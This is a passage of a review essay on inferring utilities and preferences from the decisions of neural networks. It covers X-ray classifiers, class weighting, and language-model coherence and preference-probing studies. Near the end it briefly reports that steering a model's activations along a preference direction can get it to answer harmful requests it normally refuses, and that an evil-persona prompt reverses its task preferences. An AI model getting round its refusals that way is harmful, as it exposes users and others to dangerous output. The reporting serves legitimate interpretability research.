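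The p-value comes from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the X-rays, with the averaged scores held fixed. It therefore reflects random variation in which patients were in the collection, but not in training. Averaging over 96 networks should have removed most of the variation from training, but the differences are small enough that splitting the runs in half and repeating the comparison would be a useful check.

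The result matters for anyone inferring utilities from what a network has learned. Suppose an analyst had the networks trained with β = 0.99 but didn't know the weight used in training, and assumed a capacity limit. The networks' information has the highest loss in every row, so the analyst would reject all three weights, including the true one.

### What the pseudo-cost means

Costly learning can explain why the networks trained with β = 0.99 didn't have the better information, by giving that information a higher cost. Write K for the cost of the information that goes with each weight. In hundred-thousandths of a unit of loss, the published figures imply

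2.529 ≤ K(0.7) − K(0.9) ≤ 2.548

4.463 ≤ K(0.9) − K(0.99) ≤ 9.938

In an earlier version of their paper, Caplin and colleagues plot the whole set of possible costs. In all of them, the information from β = 0.7 costs the most and the information from β = 0.99 costs the least. In their interpretation, a lower weight on pneumonia leaves more weight on the other X-rays, which are far more common, so more learning is worth its cost.

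Caplin and colleagues call K a pseudo-cost because it is the cost that would make the networks' behaviour optimal, regardless of the resources actually used to train them. They give some reasons why a training program might behave as if learning were costly. A program may stop training, or take smaller steps, when the loss stops improving, and changing the weight can affect when that happens. They also mention research on implicit regularisation, the idea that training often acts as if the loss contained an extra penalty on complicated solutions.

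None of this links K to an amount of computation. The test uses only the losses in the table, so it would give the same K whether the runs with β = 0.7 took longer than the others or every run took exactly 90 minutes. Caplin and colleagues propose comparing pseudo-costs with run time, energy use and the number of epochs. They report an average of 90 minutes per run but don't break it down by weight, so this figure can't show whether K reflects extra training time. They also doubt that learning nothing should be assumed to have zero cost for an algorithm, as it usually is for a person. Without that assumption, the data limit only the differences between costs.

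### How well costly learning passed

The tight limits on K(0.7) − K(0.9) are a sign that the costly-learning model almost failed. Using the β = 0.9 information at β = 0.7 would raise the β = 0.7 loss by 2.548 × 10⁻⁵, and the opposite switch would lower the β = 0.9 loss by 2.529 × 10⁻⁵. A swap would therefore raise the combined loss by 0.019 × 10⁻⁵, or about three millionths of its value. If the combined loss had fallen by that amount instead, no cost function would have fitted. Caplin and colleagues correctly say that they can't reject costly learning, since their estimates satisfy NIAC, but they report that only 53% of their bootstrap samples did.

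They defend the power of the test by pointing out that every other way of matching the three sets of information to the three loss functions would have failed. This must be true whenever the data pass without a tie, because only the matching with the lowest total loss satisfies NIAC. There are six possible matchings, so the data would have passed one time in six even if the class weights had no systematic effect on learning.

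The scale of the loss functions is a bigger problem. NIAC adds losses from different loss functions, so its result depends on the units of each. Caplin and colleagues use weights that sum to 1, which makes the average weight on an X-ray 0.305 when β = 0.7 but only 0.022 when β = 0.99. It would be just as natural to fix the weight on healthy patients at 1 and use 2.3, 9 or 99 for the sick. That would multiply the β = 0.7 loss by 3.3 and the β = 0.9 loss by 10. A swap between these two would then raise the β = 0.7 loss by 8.5 hundred-thousandths and lower the β = 0.9 loss by 25.3, so NIAC would clearly fail.

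This change of units should hardly affect the networks. Caplin and colleagues trained them with Adam, an algorithm that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients (the slopes of the loss). Multiplying the loss by 10 makes the gradients 10 times as large but leaves the steps almost the same. But under costly learning, higher stakes should lead to more learning, as they did for people in the ball-counting experiment. Giving each loss function a free multiplier would remove the dependence on units, but the data would then pass the test in any order, because all three loss functions rank the information in the same way.

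The capacity test doesn't have this weakness, because each of its inequalities involves only one loss function. The rejection it produced is therefore more secure than the support for costly learning.

### Weights in training or afterwards

Autor and colleagues draw practical advice from the same comparison. Suppose a hospital considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It can train a classifier with 99-to-1 weights, or train one without weights and multiply the odds afterwards. Many designers choose the first method because they assume the network will then learn what matters most to the hospital. Autor and colleagues tested this assumption by scoring both methods on the weighted loss, which the first method tries to minimise.

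They used 91,324 of the chest X-rays, each with exactly one label, which was either one of fourteen diseases or no finding. They gave one disease 99 times the weight of every other class, and in a further experiment weighted all classes in inverse proportion to their frequency. They also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving the extra weight to the class it found hardest. The table shows the average of the lowest test loss in each of five runs:

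| Extra weight on | Weighted training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Rarer X-ray classes | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

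Applying the weights after training was better on average than weighted training in all seven cases. In every case except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. If the methods were equally good, this result in any one case would happen by chance in 1 of 252 experiments. For pneumonia, applying the weights afterwards was ahead at all 40 epochs.

The effect on the labels was smaller. Autor and colleagues also measured the weighted value of correct labels, which rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, from 0.960 to 0.969 for maple trees, and from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats. It didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. We would expect this, because a score can improve a good deal without crossing the point at which the label changes.

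The pneumonia figures also depend on very few patients. About 0.3% of the training images show pneumonia, and if the share is similar in the test set, it contains only about 55 such images. The five training runs show how much the result varies with randomness in training, but not how much it would vary with other patients. The agreement across seven cases is more reassuring than the five runs in any one of them.

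The advice to train without cost weights works only if the hospital adjusts the scores afterwards. For pneumonia, scores from unweighted training did much worse on the weighted loss than scores from weighted training until Autor and colleagues adjusted them. According to their review, earlier researchers had found or suspected that it made little difference whether costs were included during training or applied afterwards. They believe they are the first to show that including costs in training can worsen results even when measured by the training objective itself.

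These results are also inconsistent with a capacity limit, because the unweighted networks had information that would have given the weighted networks a lower loss. To test costly learning, we would also need to know what unweighted loss the weighted networks' information would give, which Autor and colleagues don't report.

### When weighting reduces the reward for learning

Autor and colleagues explain their result by separating two tasks, choosing scores and learning about the images. The weights push the scores up by the right amount, but they can weaken the incentive to learn about the images. If a network will give almost any doubtful X-ray a high pneumonia score, learning more about that X-ray has little effect on the network's loss.

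Suppose an X-ray has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia, and further learning would move this to 40% or 60% with equal probability. With equal weights of 0.5, the learning reduces the expected loss by 0.0101. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 it reduces it by 0.0004, about 25 times less. In general, with a weight of w₁ on sick patients and w₀ on healthy ones, the reward for a small amount of learning at probability q is proportional to

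w₁ w₀ / ( q (1 − q) × [w₁ q + w₀ (1 − q)] )

This follows from substituting the best score into the expected loss and differentiating twice. In the example, the reward is smaller under the 99-to-1 loss than under the equal-weight loss when q is above 1%, and larger when q is below 1%. Autor and colleagues note that weighting raises the reward at extreme probabilities.

This complicates the explanation for a rare disease, because most X-rays have a very low chance of showing it. In their experiments, Autor and colleagues scaled the weights so that a network whose scores for every image were the average frequencies would have the same loss under both methods. In a two-class version of the pneumonia task, this scaling moves the crossing point to about 0.2%. At the average risk of 0.3%, the weighted loss would give about 10% less reward for learning than the unweighted one. The large reductions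 apply only to the minority of X-rays that look suspicious.

A lower reward also can't explain the result by itself, because the weighted loss is both the training objective and the measure of success. Where weighting removes most of the reward for learning, failing to learn raises the weighted loss only slightly. A network that could choose the best information for its objective would still do at least as well on that loss as any other network. So something else must stop the network from learning, such as a pseudo-cost or a training algorithm that makes poor progress when the loss is nearly flat. Autor and colleagues favour the second explanation, and say that weighting distorts the surface on which training searches for a low loss. They add that making all the weights larger wouldn't help, because designers would normally reduce the step size to compensate.

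### Explanations from statistics and optimisation

Weighted training may also do worse because it relies heavily on a few images. About 190 of the training X-rays in Autor and colleagues' experiments show pneumonia. With 99-to-1 weights, these images account for about 23% of the total weight, compared with 0.3% without weights. A large network can memorise 190 images, and would then have a low training loss without having learned much that applies to new patients. Both methods reached their lowest test loss within the first ten of 40 epochs. Autor and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had trained for long enough, but it would also happen if the networks began to memorise the training images after that.

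Training in small batches adds another source of error. The X-ray networks processed 16 images at a time, so about 95% of batches would have contained no pneumonia case. Weighted training would then consist of many small steps in one direction and an occasional very large step in the other. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 batches contained 512 images, about 51 of them cats, and weighting did harm there too. Cats carried 92% of the weight in that experiment, so the training loss gave little incentive to learn what dogs look like, although learning that might have helped the network recognise cats.

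Autor and colleagues consider one statistical explanation. Under the conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem, which include equally noisy observations, an unweighted estimate is more precise than a weighted one. They object that the unweighted scores should then have done better even without adjustment, but those scores did worse. This objection isn't convincing, because precision concerns how well a network estimates the probability of pneumonia, and a precise estimate of 5% is still a bad score under a loss that rewards 84%. The relevant comparison is between the adjusted scores, where the unweighted networks did better.

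The training settings may also have favoured unweighted training. For the vision transformer, Autor and colleagues kept the standard settings, which its designers had chosen for training without class weights. Weighted training might have done better with a different step size. This is less of a worry for the X-rays, because those settings came from a network that its designers had trained with class weights.

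Caplin and colleagues found a shortfall of about 0.4% with 99-to-1 weights, while Autor and colleagues found one of 7%. Autor and colleagues, whose networks had to distinguish many classes instead of two, suggest that weighting does more harm in more complex problems. But Caplin and colleagues also averaged the scores of 96 networks for each X-ray, which removes much of the random error that heavy weights might add to a single network's scores, and they compared β = 0.99 with β = 0.7 instead of with equal weights.

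Autor and colleagues could partly separate these explanations without training new networks, by averaging the scores from each method's five runs before comparing the losses. If the gap shrank a lot, random error in single networks would explain much of it. If it stayed near 7%, the weighted networks would probably share a systematic failure to learn, which would fit both the incentive explanation and memorisation of the same 190 X-rays. Repeating the experiment with many more pneumonia cases would help to tell those two apart, because memorisation should then do less damage.

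## What holds across the whole feasible set

An analyst who doesn't know the training loss has only the feasible set to work with, and every utility in it explains the labels equally well. Describing one member as the network's utility therefore adds an assumption that the labels don't support. It is safer to assert only what is true of every member.

Network A's labels are consistent with any cost ratio r from 0.025 to 0.89. Throughout that range, a miss is worse than a false alarm, but at most 41 times as bad. The labels don't determine whether a miss is at least 5 times as bad, because that is true only when r is 0.2 or less.

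We can also limit our predictions to labels that every utility in the set favours. For any r in the range, it is best to flag a patient with a 60% chance of pneumonia and clear one with a 1% chance. Between 2.4% and 47%, some utilities in the set favour flagging and others favour clearing, so we should make no prediction. Economists already do this for shoppers. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, credit Hal Varian with showing in 1982 that a consistent shopper's past purchases narrow down the baskets she could buy at new prices, even if no one chooses a utility function for her.

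### Finding the limits of a ratio

Suppose a network sorts 3,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of three classes:

| | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "ship" | Labelled "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 850 | 30 | 120 |
| Ships | 20 | 940 | 40 |
| Cars | 100 | 10 | 890 |

We want the smallest and largest possible values of u(truck, truck) / u(ship, ship). As before, only correct labels have utility, written v_a for class a. The largest value is the solution of a linear program:

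maximise v_truck

subject to: v_ship = 1, no v is negative, and for every pair of labels a and b,

(items of class b labelled a) × v_b ≤ (items of class a labelled a) × v_a

If we fix v_ship at 1, the ratio v_truck/v_ship is just v_truck, and the problem stays linear. Minimising v_truck under the same constraints gives the smallest possible ratio. The images labelled "ship" set the upper limit, 940/30 or about 31, and the images labelled "truck" set the lower limit, 20/850 or about 0.024. If several networks share a utility, we include the constraints from all of them. In the separate-utility model, we also include the costs and the pairwise inequalities, and find the limits for one network at a time.

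The range from 0.024 to 31 includes 1, so the labels don't show whether a correct "truck" is worth more than, less than, or the same as a correct "ship". They show only that a correct "truck" is worth at most 31 times as much as a correct "ship", and a correct "ship" at most about 42 times as much as a correct "truck".

Even these limits depend on giving errors a utility of zero. If the utilities of errors can vary, we have to compare harms instead, because adding a constant to all the utilities for trucks changes u(truck, truck) but no decision. Calling a truck a ship can then be 200 times as harmful as calling a ship a truck, or not harmful at all, and both fit the table because the utilities for cars can compensate. For example, if calling a car a truck is much worse than calling it a ship, the 100 cars labelled "truck" count heavily against that label, which is then justified only if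 calling a truck a ship is also very harmful.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, we can predict without running a solver that the range includes 1. If every correct label has a utility of 1, a network fails NIAS only if it assigns some label to more items from another class than from the label's own class. The test set contains equal numbers of each class, so no reasonably accurate network will fail. In the shared-utility model, suitable costs always exist when NIAS holds. In the separate-utility model, we can set each network's information cost equal to its accuracy, so that each network gets the same net utility from its own information as from any other network's.

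So equal utilities almost certainly belong to the feasible set for all five architectures, and no ranking of the classes holds across it. That includes Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's statement that VGG16 prioritises trucks over ships, as the reversals between training schedules would suggest. Network A's labels do reveal an order, because the network makes more errors in total than it would by flagging nobody, but there is no such evidence when a network's labels give up no accuracy.

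### The same network with a different mix of patients

Network A flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. If we test it on other mixes of the same kinds of X-ray, those two rates stay the same, but the limits on r move:

| Share of patients who are sick | Range for r | Harm of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 to 8 | 0.125 to 4.5 |
| 10% | 0.025 to 0.89 | 1.1 to 40.5 |
| 1% | 0.002 to 0.08 | 12 to 446 |

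The ranges for 50% and 1% don't overlap, so no single utility fits both sets of decisions. An analyst who evaluated this network on the first test set would say that a miss is at most 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who evaluated it on the last would say at least 12 times.

A utility maximiser would have changed its labels. Suppose a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Among 1,000 patients of whom 10 are sick, Network A misses 2 and raises 99 false alarms, which is as harmful as 107 false alarms. Clearing everyone would miss all 10 sick patients, which is only as harmful as 40 false alarms. A decision maker with access to the scores could do better still. If the scores were calibrated when 10% of patients were sick, the true odds of sickness for every X-ray are now one-eleventh of what its score implies, so the best threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.73. A frozen network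 keeps the old threshold because nothing in it responds to the share of patients who are sick.

The reason is visible in NIAS if we write it before dividing by the share of items that received the label:

sum over x of p(x) × p(a | x) × [u(x, b) − u(x, a)] ≤ 0

The prior p(x) and the utilities for class x appear only as a product. If a class becomes half as common and its utilities double, neither the inequality nor V(k, j), the value of one network's information to another, changes. A group of frozen networks that passes the test with one mix of classes will therefore pass it with every other mix, with rescaled utilities. Dividing r by the odds of sickness in the test set gives the limits that don't depend on the mix. For Network A, these are 0.22 and 8, or 20%/90% and 80%/10%, so they follow directly from its error rates.

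It is reasonable to test a network only on the mix of images it was built for, but an outside analyst may not know that mix, and it may have little to do with anyone's needs. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy take their prior from the CIFAR-10 test images, which are balanced because the people who compiled them chose equal numbers from each class. On photographs from a harbour with 99 ships for every truck, the same error rates would make every truck-to-ship ratio in the feasible set 99 times as large.

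### Fit, prediction and computation

The claim that the network's decisions fit a utility model is modest. The claim that the model predicts the network's next decisions is stronger, and the claim that the network computes something like a utility is about its internal workings. None of these claims implies another, so each needs its own evidence.

The separate-utility model can't support a claim of fit, because the decisions could not have failed its test. It can also mislead us about why networks differ. It assigns different utilities to the 20 networks in each CIFAR-10 test, although they differed only in how long they had trained. Equal utilities almost certainly fit all 20 as well, so we can't conclude that a network's priorities changed as it trained.

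To show that a utility model predicts decisions, we have to test it on new decisions and compare it with a rival forecast. Aguiar and Kashaev took a general forecasting program, trained it further on simulated shoppers who always satisfied Afriat's test, and used it to predict the choices of 154 real people in a laboratory. The extra training reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5 to 15 choices. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied the test over all 50 of their choices, so a utility model can improve predictions even about people whose decisions don't fit it. But the program could also have gained from learning how budgets work. To check whether utility maximisation itself helped, we would compare this training with training on simulated shoppers who spend their whole budget but choose inconsistently.

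Evidence about a network's computation has to come from inside the network, and for an image classifier it is hard to say what to look for. Adding 1.39 to the logit for "pneumonia" multiplies the odds implied by the score by 4. A designer might make this change because pneumonia has become more common or because missing it has become more harmful, and the network's arithmetic would be the same in both cases. So even if we found such a term in a network, we couldn't call it a utility without knowing why it was there. An ordinary image classifier also has no input that describes the stakes, so we can't vary the stakes and watch for a response, as we can with a language model by changing its instructions.

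### Coherence tests for language models

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing language models for consistency without labelled data. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. Someone who bets equal amounts against both statements at those odds will make a profit of 5 cents per dollar staked, whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that a sure profit is possible exactly when no probability distribution fits the model's answers. The size of the best guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the answers are.

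Andrews treats choices in the same way, using Afriat's theorem for shopping decisions and a later result by Echenique and Saito for choices under uncertainty. Choices can fail these tests because the experimenter sets the prices. A common index of violations is the largest share of each budget that we can count without finding a contradiction. It is 1 for consistent choices and 0.8 for the tea and coffee shopper, whose rejected basket cost $4 out of $5. According to Andrews, an earlier experiment found average values above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, but with only two goods and relatively few budgets. Aguiar and Kashaev doubt that the index is reliable, citing evidence that it is highly sensitive to how the experimenter designs the measurement.

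Andrews notes that the theorems work in both directions, so once a model passes, no further test of the same data could reject it as irrational. But a pass doesn't restrict what the model's objective could be. For example, a model that always gives a 99% chance of rain is consistent. Andrews suggests that, once a model has passed, researchers could examine the whole set of beliefs and utilities that fit its choices, which is the rule we started with.

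In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) accepts these tests as diagnostics of a trained system but not as evidence that it has a stable utility function, because the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. He also warns that comparisons reveal only differences in utility, as do a classifier's labels.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility function to the choices, and concluded that models form increasingly coherent value systems as they become more capable.

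Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether it extends to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative.

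Across 16 configurations of language models, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never moved in the wrong direction. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%. When asked to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models chose the better one 97% of the time.

This test is strict because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that about 8% of steps were dips. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. It ranked a choice for the outcome above a choice against it about 92% of the time, compared with 66% after they shuffled the seven versions. So a utility-like trend predicted most choices, even though many sequences contained a contradiction.

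The results are also relevant to whether coherence grows with capability. GPT-5.4 passed less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, whether or not the models could reason before answering. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models tested with and without it, but GLM-4.5's rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

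### The case for real preferences

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model's preferences are easier to inspect than a person's, because researchers can observe the mechanism that turns a menu of options into a choice. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) carry out such an inspection in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which provides the strongest case among these studies for treating recovered utilities as real preferences.

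Researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which task each model chose to do. From these choices they estimated a utility for every task. They then looked for a direction in each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a task, along which a task's position matched its utility. On tasks not used to find the direction, the correlation between position and utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On whole topics left out of the fitting, it was still 0.83 and 0.87.

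A direction could predict choices only because it tracks a task's subject. To check this, Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's preferences while keeping the tasks fixed. Under the default assistant role, scores based on Gemma's activations were 4.5 points lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. When Gemma was instructed to play an evil character, they were 1.2 points higher for harmful tasks. A comparison method that used a separate program's encoding of the same conversations still ranked harmful tasks lower.

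Finally, Gilg and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations, pushing them along the direction for one task in a pair and against it for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% when they pushed strongly against it to 99% when they pushed strongly for it. Pushing equally hard along a random direction had no effect. A claim about computation needs this kind of evidence, and nothing comparable exists for the utilities recovered from the image classifiers. The task utilities were also much more stable than those for trucks and ships. When the researchers removed any one of the five sources of tasks and re-estimated the utilities, the new values correlated at 0.93 or higher with the old ones.

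The case has gaps, since the intervention did not work on Qwen, the larger model, and several unrelated directions predicted the choices. Gilg and colleagues claim only that a preference direction exists, not that it is unique. Their direction also separates true statements from false ones, and pushing along it can make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They take the result for true statements as a sign that the direction is general, but that result is also consistent with a broad signal of approval or willingness to comply, of which preference between tasks is only one part.

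Preferences measured in one kind of choice may also fail to affect other behaviour. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reviews encouraging evidence, including an experiment in which models' stated topic preferences often predicted their choices in a virtual environment when those choices were costly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites less favourable results, in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A utility that has no effect on effort describes less of a model's behaviour than the word "values" suggests.

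Preferences also vary with the role a model plays. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, although both came from Gemma. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each set of questions, because there is no clear reason to expect consistent answers across roles. Anyone describing a language model's preferences should therefore specify the role as well as the model, just as anyone describing Network A's cost ratio has to specify the mix of patients.
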